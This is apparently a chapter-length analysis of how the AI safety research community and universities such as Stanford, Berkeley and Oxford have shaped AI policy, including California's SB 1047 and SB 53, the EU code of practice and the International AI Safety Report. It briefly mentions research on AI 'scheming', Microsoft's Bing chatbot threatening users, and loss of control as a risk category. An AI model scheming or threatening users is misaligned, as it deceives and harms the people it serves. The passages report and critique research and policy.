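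Ahmed and her co-authors argue that people interested in effective altruism, in the distant future and in threats to human survival have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". The work is a qualitative description of that community's practices, not a measurement of its size or effects. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the team worked, they looked at four places in which the community makes and passes on its ideas:

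- career advice and web forums, which bring newcomers in and tell them which jobs would do the most good;
- forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which make the problem feel urgent;
- research papers on AI safety;
- prize competitions, which pay people to work on the community's questions.

The effective altruism community's forums, forecasts, job recommendations and papers support one another. A student might read the forums, see a forecast that powerful AI is close, take a recommended job at an AI company, and write papers that the forums then discuss. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, the community has a voice in most discussions of AI. GovAI's fellowships play a similar role, though applicants also come from well outside effective altruism.

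Beyond the selection effect, money can draw in people who don't share the beliefs. Ahmed described computer science professors who used FTX grants to buy themselves out of a term's teaching and thought of the grants as ordinary research money.

Ahmed's team uses "epistemic community" more loosely than Haas did, to mean people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, without requiring the common policy aim in his definition. People who agree that AI could be catastrophic disagree sharply about what to do. Some want to stop building it, and others found companies to build it more safely.

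Jacob Metcalf, who edited the article's special issue with Jenna Burrell, said that earlier reviewers had found several of its papers too negative about the community or too sweeping. He replied that the papers were empirical work that paid attention to history. The editors then arranged what Metcalf called a "supportive" peer review, in which the contributors reviewed one another. This is an awkward remedy, since the issue criticizes the community for being insular. Ahmed had also worked at the AI Now Institute, which belongs to a rival camp that the study deliberately leaves out. The AI ethics community has its own conferences, funders and reading lists, so without a comparison a reader can't tell how much of the pattern is peculiar to AI safety.

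### The price of leaving academia

Transformer, an online publication on AI, has published the most sympathetic criticism of the AI safety community's separation from academia. In its account, advanced AI research became too expensive for universities, and much safety research moved to companies and non-profits. Researchers there built their own system for training, funding and publishing, and their work often appears first on a web forum.

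They gained speed, money and freedom. Even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time in a field where new models keep coming out. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers also have more freedom at the non-profits than at the companies. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff there reviewed papers for unflattering implications and commented mostly on appearances.

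This closeness meant less outside scrutiny and less of the public trust that comes with it. A small group of friends, colleagues and partners who share a few funders can mistake their agreement for evidence. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, to 1970s research on teaching language to apes. According to the paper, a close-knit group of researchers in each field hoped or feared to find something and read too much into their results. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so the community itself helped pay for this criticism.

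Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. One person did the coding, and with so few papers the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, which would still be low for a field concerned with catastrophe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that more than four in five collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics community.

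Researchers interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought that the two communities had compatible goals and that the difficulty was meeting the right people, so dislike may not explain the divide. Experts in the study welcomed a conference meant to bring the two sides together, but felt that it still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

These criticisms concern technical safety research more than policy work, and GovAI is less closed than the research community they describe. Its 2025 papers include a trial of AI tools for legal work with law professors and a survey with the OECD. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed Luca Righetti's GovAI report on AI and bioterrorism. That may be a tougher review than many journals provide, but an organisation that arranges its own reviews can also choose to skip them.

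Staying at Oxford did not guarantee scrutiny either. FHI spent 19 years there, and its known dispute with its faculty was over hiring and fundraising. The Oxford Martin initiative has to follow university rules that no longer apply to GovAI. The two now study many of the same questions, and Ord works for the initiative and sits on GovAI's board.

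## Stanford, Berkeley and California's frontier AI law, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by AI. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold Anderljung and colleagues had used as an example the year before. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directed Stanford's AI institute, was among its best-known opponents. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and on the same day he asked Li and two others to advise California on what to do instead. Legislators later copied parts of their advice almost word for word into a narrower law, SB 53.

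### Stanford HAI

Stanford opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) in 2019 under Li, a computer scientist, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost. Li had created ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that helped to start the current era of AI, and had spent a sabbatical in 2017 and 2018 as a vice-president at Google. HAI's early advisory council included Reid Hoffman, Eric Schmidt and Jerry Yang, a co-founder of Yahoo. A set of research grants is named after Hoffman and his wife, and one of HAI's senior economists holds a chair named after Yang and his wife. Companies can pay to become affiliates. No single donor has as much influence over HAI as Open Philanthropy had over CSET, but many of HAI's supporters have a stake in the technology industry.

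HAI is best known for the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on AI research, investment, test results and legislation that journalists and officials often quote. The Index's supporters have included Google, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. It makes no policy recommendations, so it comes close to the role that Pielke called the science arbiter, though its editors still choose what to count. Daniel Zhang, who managed the Index and was lead author of the 2021 and 2022 editions, came from CSET and is now HAI's chief of staff.

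HAI also teaches officials, on a larger scale than any other institute described so far. Stanford HAI's *Empowering Policymakers* (2025) reports that more than 10,000 people registered over three years for a course for federal employees that HAI ran with the General Services Administration and the White House budget office. Another online course for public servants enrolled over 1,700. On 6 December 2024, 35 California policymakers traveled from Sacramento to Stanford for a day of lectures, including one on how to govern the large general-purpose models that HAI's researchers call foundation models.

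The programme for congressional staff is smaller and more sociable. According to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 24 staffers came to Stanford for three days in August 2026. Eleven worked for Democrats, ten for Republicans and three for committees. Stanford professors gave most of the talks, on subjects from chips and hospitals to energy and privacy law. The speakers at the main dinner were Li; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state who sits on the board of the AI company C3.ai; and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. One of the invited staffers was senior counsel to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which constantly discusses the export controls that cost Nvidia so much. The closing conversation featured John Hennessy, a former Stanford president who chairs Google's parent company, Alphabet.

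Civil society had a smaller place on the programme. Its clearest representative was Deborah Raji, who had criticised the Horizon fellowships in 2023. She held a fellowship at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and was about to join HAI. HAI acts as a broker here because it decides who meets the people who draft federal bills, and it gave the evening events to executives. There is no evidence that a dinner with Huang changed anyone's vote.

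HAI also has an interest of its own. Universities can't afford the computing power that companies use, and HAI's leaders have pressed the federal government for years to supply it through a National AI Research Resource. Li sat on the official task force that planned the resource. Researchers short of computing power have good reason to want it, but HAI's leaders are also asking for public money for universities.

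### Li, World Labs and the veto

The California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 1047 in its September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*. The bill would have required a developer to write a safety plan before training a model that cost over $100 million, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have updated the rules. If a model killed or injured people or damaged property, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

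Li criticized the bill in Fortune in August 2024. She argued that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that its shutdown rule would discourage companies from releasing models for anyone to download. University researchers depend on those models, so she expected academic work to suffer. She also said the bill did nothing about existing harms such as bias and faked images. Her objection to the shutdown rule was out of date, because Wiener had already limited the rule to models still under the developer's control. No university was spending $100 million on a training run, so the bill could only have hurt academics indirectly. Her broader concern about open models was stronger, since a developer might still have been held responsible for copies it could no longer supervise.

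Li was also starting World Labs, a company that builds AI to model three-dimensional space. It launched publicly in September 2024 with $230 million from investors. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against SB 1047, was one of the main investors, and Nvidia's investment arm also took part. These ties are weak evidence that Li's business interests shaped her view of the bill. A start-up with $230 million was unlikely to spend $100 million on one model, so the bill would probably not have applied to World Labs. Geoffrey Hinton, another investor, supported the bill, and Li's view fits what she had said for years about open research. Andreessen Horowitz could benefit from a Stanford professor's support without changing her mind, which is another example of the selection effect.

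Her opposition carried weight with politicians. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li's view when she came out against the bill in August 2024. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress from California also opposed it, and Newsom had his own reasons to avoid a fight with the state's richest industry, so it is unclear whether he would have signed it if Li had kept quiet. Academics also disagreed about the bill. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig all backed it.

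Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules would apply whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

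### Who wrote the advice

Newsom's other two advisers were Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley, who had previously spent more than twenty years at Microsoft, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Cuéllar has since returned to Stanford, where he is a senior fellow of HAI. The three called their project the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024), they said they would publish a draft early in 2025, invite comments, and deliver a final version to the governor and legislature by the summer, and they kept to that timetable.

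Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June. Of its 23 authors, 14 were at Stanford, five at Berkeley and four at Carnegie, one of whom was also at Harvard. None listed an affiliation with a company, trade union or civil rights group. The Stanford authors included Elena Cryst, Drew Spence and Daniel Zhang, three of the HAI staff who organise its courses for officials. All contributors took part as individual scholars, and their institutions did not endorse the report.

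The 24 people who reviewed the draft included Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Helen Toner of CSET and Miles Brundage, formerly of Oxford and OpenAI. Bengio and Lessig, who had supported the vetoed SB 1047, also reviewed it. Newsom had chosen a known opponent of the bill as one of three leaders, but she and her colleagues included reviewers who disagreed with her.

Bommasani and colleagues offered eight principles, most of which amount to "trust but verify", and took no position on any bill. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state should use their knowledge, but it should also require them to publish information that outsiders can check. Laws should balance benefits against risks. Officials should act early, because first decisions about a technology are hard to undo, and they should count forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence. The state should protect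 whistleblowers, encourage outside testing, collect reports of harm after a model's release, and set each rule's threshold to suit its purpose.

To explain why they thought publicity mattered, Bommasani and colleagues cited tobacco companies, which suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies, which knew more about climate change than they told the public. They said AI companies need not have the same motives. They also gave more encouraging examples, such as seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in all new cars from 1968, without making cars less useful or American carmakers less competitive. Bommasani and colleagues thought society had only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

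### Sixty comments

The draft came out on 18 March 2025, and the public had until 8 April to respond. According to CalMatters, a non-profit news site, both Wiener and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised it. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy criticized it, saying that its advice was mostly to wait and see and that this could stall bills about harms already documented.

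The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington, sent one of the more detailed responses. It supported the emphasis on openness but warned of "transparency-washing", in which companies publish documents without giving anything up or revealing much. It asked for more precise disclosure rules, ways for outsiders to test models before release, and consideration of the First Amendment, since American courts limit the government's power to compel speech.

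Bommasani and colleagues received over 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academics, companies and non-profit groups, a wider mix than the group that wrote the report. They summarised the criticisms without naming the critics and then listed their changes. These included a passage on the First Amendment, more on whistleblowers who aren't employees, sharper criticism of relying on computing power alone, and several paragraphs of new evidence about risk. In May, for instance, Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons.

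The California Report on Frontier AI Policy left out more of the public's suggestions than it added. People had asked for rules on particular uses of AI, help for workers and students, public money for computing, and an honest assessment of whether California's agencies had the skill to regulate. The report listed these as out of scope because its writers took Governor Newsom's request to be about frontier models. It also left out labour, the environment and much everyday misuse. In the clearest case of agenda-setting in this episode, Newsom set these limits when he worded the request, and Stanford and Berkeley accepted them.

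The summary is more than most expert bodies publish, but it is anonymous, so nobody can match a change in the text to the company or campaign group that asked for it.

### From the report to the law

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. In March Wiener told CalMatters that his office was considering which recommendations from the working group's draft report to add. After the final report appeared in June, he added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly outside audits starting in 2030, to carry out the working group's advice on independent assessment. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

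The enacted text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws that CSET's staff maintain. The law's opening findings credit the working group by name with "sound principles". The finding on how policymakers can protect consumers while using industry expertise matches the group's fourth principle word for word, and four more findings are lightly edited versions of other principles.

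Bommasani and colleagues called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislature kept the sentence but removed third-party evaluations from it.

| Subject | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers disclose risks, safeguards and their reasons for judging a model safe | Large developers publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and summaries of their assessments with each new model |
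| Security | Developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft | The framework must cover this, but companies may redact details |
| Outside testing | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for the researchers who do it | Large developers state how far they used outside evaluators; no audits and no protection for researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Covers such dangers, but only for employees who work on safety risks |
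| Incidents | Developers must report, users may | Developers report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk; the public may also report |
| Who is covered | Don't use computing power alone, avoid thresholds based on company size, and make the measure easy to change | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue; a state department recommends changes each year |
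| Data and use | Developers disclose where training data came from, and distributors report how widely people use models | Nothing on either, though a separate California law covers training data |

Legislators removed the audits in amendments of 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that legislators had narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, excluded contractors from the whistleblower rules, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They barred cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers.

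Trade groups still opposed the resulting bill, and they cited the working group's advice against it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations quoted the group's warning about thresholds based on company size, which used the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese firm with a powerful model. They were right that the bill's revenue threshold ignored this advice. They also used the group's caution about disclosing security flaws to argue for less reporting. Anthropic quoted the same document in favour of the bill. Every side can easily use advice that takes no position on legislation, a drawback of the honest broker's role that Pielke doesn't mention in his definition.

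The legislature's choice of scope also left Newsom's main objection unanswered. He had vetoed SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models, but SB 53 has the same limit and puts its heaviest duties on the richest companies. The legislature conceded in the bill's findings that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks and that another law may then be needed.

### What became of SB 1047

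SB 53 kept the whistleblower rules, the published safety plans and CalCompute. It dropped the state board, the power to stop a dangerous release, the shutdown requirement, the audits, and customer checks by operators of large computing clusters. Above all, it dropped liability for harms. In *What They Are Saying*, a September 2025 press release, Senator Scott Wiener stated that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". A company can be fined for failing to publish a required document, misleading the public, hiding an incident or breaking its own plan. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

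Most of what remained was already company practice. Wiener wrote that the law "codifies" voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic told the legislature that the requirements would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without them competition might tempt companies to disclose less. Guarding against that is a real benefit, since CDT had noted in its comments that some companies were already publishing less.

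Each company writes its own framework, and the law sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Whether the law reflects industry capture depends on what would otherwise have happened. It is much weaker than SB 1047, which suggests capture if that bill could have become law, but if the alternative was another veto, Californians gained enforceable promises where they had voluntary ones.

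Haas's test is to consider what policy would have looked like without the experts. It is easier to apply here than in Oxford or Washington because New York provides a comparison. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 without a similar group of experts. The bill required safety plans and incident reports, as California's law did, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The basic design therefore did not depend on Stanford and Berkeley, although New York's legislators could have read the March draft. The California committee credited the working group with the requirements for a report with each released model and a channel for complaints inside the company, neither of which was in New York's bill.

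The group's larger contribution was probably political. Wiener already had most of the ideas in 2024 but could not get Newsom to sign his bill. A report by the governor's own advisers, one of whom had opposed that bill, made it easier for Newsom to sign the second one. The report did not prevent the audits from being dropped after companies objected to them.

California's version then spread. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027, now carries a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, a tenth of the amount the legislature first passed. The act kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In July 2026 Illinois revived the dropped audit requirement, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month.

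SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it. One staffer at HAI's August 2026 boot camp works for Representative Jay Obernolte on bills for a national AI framework that would preempt the state law.

The universities also gained from SB 53. It directs a 14-member body to plan CalCompute, to be housed within the University of California if possible, and reserves four of the seats for academic and national laboratories, three for labour, and three for ethicists and consumer or other public interest advocates. The University of California registered its support for the bill. The plan predates the working group, which had treated public computing as outside its task, so Chayes and her colleagues can't be accused of adding it for their own benefit. CalCompute depends on money that the legislature must approve separately.

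### The fight over "evidence-based" policy

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence echoed a wider argument that Bommasani, Li and 15 others made in 2024 in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that the risks behind "highly committal" policies "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They proposed milestones such as a list of the ways AI could cause harm and research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine.

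Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that requiring strong evidence before regulating delays the rules that would produce that evidence. Companies hold most of the evidence and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening its users in February 2023, the company fixed it and never published an account of what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and they can't collect data on an accident that hasn't happened. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, completed nine flights before it exploded on its tenth. Casper and colleagues added that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had spent decades calling for more research as a way of avoiding regulation.

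Casper and colleagues also criticised the article for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. Joelle Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies: Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl.). In October 2024 the authors added a note that "several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation". Casper and colleagues thought this did not fix the problem, because the note did not name the authors or the companies.

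They were right about disclosure. A legislator who reads a warning against hasty regulation should know that some of the signatories own parts of companies that regulation could affect, and naming them would have taken one line. These financial interests are weaker evidence of why the signatories held their views. The other signatories included Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and neither is obviously sympathetic to the industry. Casper and colleagues themselves warned against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

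The two sides were also closer on policy than the quarrel suggests. The 2024 article applied its high standard to "highly committal" measures, and it also called for incident reporting and for study of transparency rules. Casper and colleagues wanted governments to start with rules requiring companies to document and disclose what they do. The two sides disagreed about what to do next and about how legislators would interpret a slogan about evidence. Members of Congress had already used the lack of evidence as a reason to reject California's SB 1047 altogether.

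The Stanford group responded most fully in the California report, for which Bommasani was a lead writer, Li a co-leader and Liang a senior adviser. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence-based policymaking "is not limited to data and observations of realized harms", and gave the example that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. They recommended "evidence-generating policy", similar to what Casper and colleagues had asked for in February, and used the same tobacco and oil companies as warnings. They did not say that the criticism had persuaded them, though CDT had cited it in its comments on the draft. In July 2025 many of the same authors argued again in the journal *Science* that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as draw on it.

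This was a real concession on the standard of proof, but they gave no comparable answer on disclosure. The California report's list of contributors puts Li and Liang under Stanford, with no mention of companies, and Stoica, who reviewed the draft, under Berkeley. So three of the five people whose undisclosed ties had caused the row helped with an official state document that left out the same ties. Li's role at World Labs was public by then, and HAI's own boot camp programme describes her as the company's chief executive. Newsom's office could have asked for a statement of interests, as medical journals do.

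Several academics have proposed a standing scientific body that would state what experts agree on. This would not remove the difficulty, because many of the people qualified to sit on it also work for AI companies or have founded them.

### Grading the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and Liang helped to create, is the best evidence that Stanford's researchers can act against the industry's wishes. It scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company reveals where its training data came from, who labelled the data and how many people use the model.

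In October 2023 ten developers scored an average of 37 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Meta scored highest with 54. Google, a supporter of HAI's AI Index, got 40, and Amazon got 12. The average rose to 58 in May 2024, when 14 developers took part. Part of the rise came from a change of method, because the researchers now asked companies to submit reports, and some companies used them to disclose information for the first time. The transparency index therefore led some companies to publish more, whether or not it influenced legislators.

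The average score fell from 58 to 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had changed many of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The researchers still concluded that transparency had got worse. SB 53 took effect the following month, so these scores are a useful baseline for judging the law.

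The California report drew directly on the Index. Bommasani and colleagues used its 2024 results, in which developers averaged 47% for openness about risks, 31% for safeguards and 15% for their models' effects on society. They presented these gaps as the reason for new disclosure rules. SB 53 addresses risks and safeguards but leaves out effects on society.

A low transparency score embarrasses a company but does it little other harm, and companies find a disclosure law easier to accept than any other kind. Researchers who had spent two years measuring transparency may have seen the AI problem as a lack of transparency. Their measurements were sound and the companies were secretive, but labour economists or product liability lawyers with the same commission might have given Newsom different recommendations.

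### A university as tester

Publishing a safety plan doesn't show that the plan works, so the California report recommended outside testing, which SB 53 mostly left out. New York is trying to provide some of that testing. In November 2026 the state backed a centre at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY), that is to test frontier AI systems with public money.

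A testing centre changes the university's position because its findings could delay a product or lead to an investigation, whereas HAI, CSET and GovAI advise governments about companies. State funding avoids the trouble that Open Philanthropy's investments caused for CSET, although a governor can cut the centre's budget as easily as a donor can.

Access to models may be harder to secure than money. Anyone can question a released chatbot, but testing a model before its release, or without its safeguards, requires the developer's cooperation. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing the account or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked the companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. The California group endorsed the idea,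 but SB 53 does not include it. Unless New York secures access by law or by contract, the companies will set the conditions under which Binghamton's researchers test their models.

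## Professors who chair official processes: the EU code, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Newsom's advisers wrote a report that legislators could ignore, but governments elsewhere have given academics more to do. The European Commission chose 13 experts, most of them at universities, to draft a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. The British government put Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal in charge of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science for the governments that attend the AI summits. In February 2026 the United Nations General Assembly appointed a scientific panel of 40 people, who elected Bengio as one of their two chairs. All three processes recruited people as individuals, so no university is responsible for the results.

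| | EU code, 2024 to 2025 | International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | UN panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The Commission's AI Office | Britain names the chair, who picks the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who pays | The Commission | The British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, with UN staff in support |
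| Who writes | The 13 chairs and vice-chairs | Bengio's writing group | The members, with three drafters from the UN University |
| Companies | Written comments, open meetings and separate workshops with the chairs | Comments on drafts | Five members work for companies that develop AI |
| Civil society | Written comments and open meetings | Comments on drafts | A few members, such as the journalist Maria Ressa |
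| Conflicts of interest | No interests that could affect a chair's independence | Britain assessed its contract with Bengio's institute but keeps the assessment private | Members must disclose their interests, but the July 2026 report published none |

### Drafting the EU code

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but gives little detail on how. The code sets out the steps. Signing it is voluntary, but it is close to law in effect. A company that signs can use the code to show that it is complying, while one that doesn't has to convince the Commission some other way, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

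The Commission divided the work among four groups.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (ELLIS Alicante), Alexander Peukert (Goethe University Frankfurt) | Rishi Bommasani (Stanford), Céline Castets-Renard (Ottawa) |
| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) | Marta Ziosi (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), Alexander Zacherl (independent) |
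| Technical safeguards | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal) | Daniel Privitera (KIRA Center, Berlin), Nitarshan Rajkumar (Cambridge) |
| Companies' internal risk management | Marietje Schaake (Stanford) | Markus Anderljung (GovAI), Anka Reuel (Stanford) |

None of the 13 worked for a model developer, but the independence rule did not cover philanthropic money, and GovAI's donors include people who have invested in Anthropic. The 13 also came from a small pool. Three had posts at Stanford, and Bengio, Privitera and Bommasani were working on the International AI Safety Report at the same time.

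Almost 1,000 people took part in the process, which opened with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March and took written comments on each. They were due to finish by 2 May 2025, but the final code came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission had announced these at the start, reasoning that developers would have to carry out the code, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants. The Act makes a similar distinction, letting the Commission invite developers and national authorities to participate in drawing up a code, while academics, campaigners and others "may support the process".

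Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that the workshops gave companies such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI privileged access, while campaigners in the big online meetings could do little more than vote for one another's questions on a web tool. They also criticised the consultancies the Commission had hired to help run the process, including Wavestone, which sells services built on Microsoft's products.

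The Commission's promise of minutes is a fair answer to complaints of secrecy but a weaker one to complaints of inequality, because people who read afterwards what a company told a chair have missed the chance to reply.

### What happened to fundamental rights

Unequal access matters most if it changed the text, and comparing the successive drafts partly shows whether it did. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory with a highly capable model would have to assess, along with cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over AI, manipulation and the automation of AI research. The second draft narrowed the item to illegal discrimination. The third made it optional, placing it with other threats to fundamental rights among the risks that companies might consider. Four compulsory risks remained: weapons, loss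 of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In the month the third draft appeared, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that making assessment of the other risks voluntary was dangerous and undemocratic.

Birhane and colleagues write that the drafters diluted the code at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. That is accurate for the third draft but slightly too strong for the final version. The July text kept the four compulsory risks but also requires signatories to search for others in a structured way, and to consider fundamental rights when they do. The company still decides whether any risk it finds counts as systemic, so it can exclude discrimination as long as it explains why.

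There is a respectable legal argument for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and a weaker model can discriminate against job applicants just as well as a stronger one. The Act also covers hiring software in its rules on high-risk uses. But the same definition names fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can damage, and harmful manipulation stayed on the compulsory list even though weaker models can manipulate people too. The high-risk rules have also become a less reliable fallback, because the EU has since postponed them by 16 months, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

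It is hard to say who caused the change. Industry wanted a shorter list, but the Trump administration was also pressing the Commission to soften its rules, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was calling for deregulation. Under that government pressure, the chairs might have dropped discrimination from the list even without the company workshops.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

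Meta's refusal to sign is some evidence that the companies didn't get everything they wanted. It also helps to explain why they were likely to get more than the campaigners did. A voluntary code has very little effect if no company signs it, so the chairs needed the companies' signatures. Campaign groups had no signature to withhold, so even neutral chairs would have had a reason to give way to developers first.

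### Bengio's report

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit agreed to commission a survey of what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*).

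Bengio had a great deal of control over the report. According to the commentator Peter Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, the chair set the scope and chose the writers and senior advisers. Government nominees could comment on drafts, but the experts kept full discretion over the content. This gave them more freedom than climate scientists have at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summary of each report line by line.

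The writers survey research and make no policy recommendations. They may use work that no journal has reviewed, and Bommasani says they judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it discusses methods, limitations and opposing views. Important results in AI often appear first on a company's website, so a rule limited to journals would leave the report years out of date. But the flexible rule depends heavily on who the writers are, and it allows developers' own accounts of their models as sources.

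The 2025 edition had a broad group of writers, including Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, Deborah Raji, who had criticised the Horizon fellowships in Congress, and both Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who were on opposite sides of the dispute over "evidence-based" policy. On that dispute, the report described what it called an "evidence dilemma" in terms both men could have accepted. Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, while those that wait may be unprepared when the harm comes.

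The 2025 report also records disagreement about loss of control. Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it fairly unlikely but so serious that it deserves attention anyway. The report doesn't attach names or numbers to these positions, so a minister reading it can't tell how many experts hold each view or whether the split follows employers and funders.

### Who employs the writers

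The report's secretariat is in Britain's AI Security Institute, and some of the support staff work at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would award Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. Its first stated reason was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair. Kahl finds the reasoning practical, because the report needed writers who answered to its chair and Mila could employ them. Under this arrangement the writers depend on Bengio, which protects them from British officials.

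Officials assessed conflicts of interest before awarding the contract, as British law requires for contracts like this. A minister was asked in the House of Lords to publish the assessment or a summary, and replied that the law only requires the government to confirm that the assessment exists.

A separate British grant raises a harder question, because it comes from a fund that Bengio advises. In July 2025 he joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the AI Security Institute. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists and was supporting 60 projects. Bengio leads one of them at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI, with a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months. Together with the Mila contract, this brings the support arranged by the British government for two organisations that Bengio founded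 to about £1.4 million, though none of it is a payment to him.

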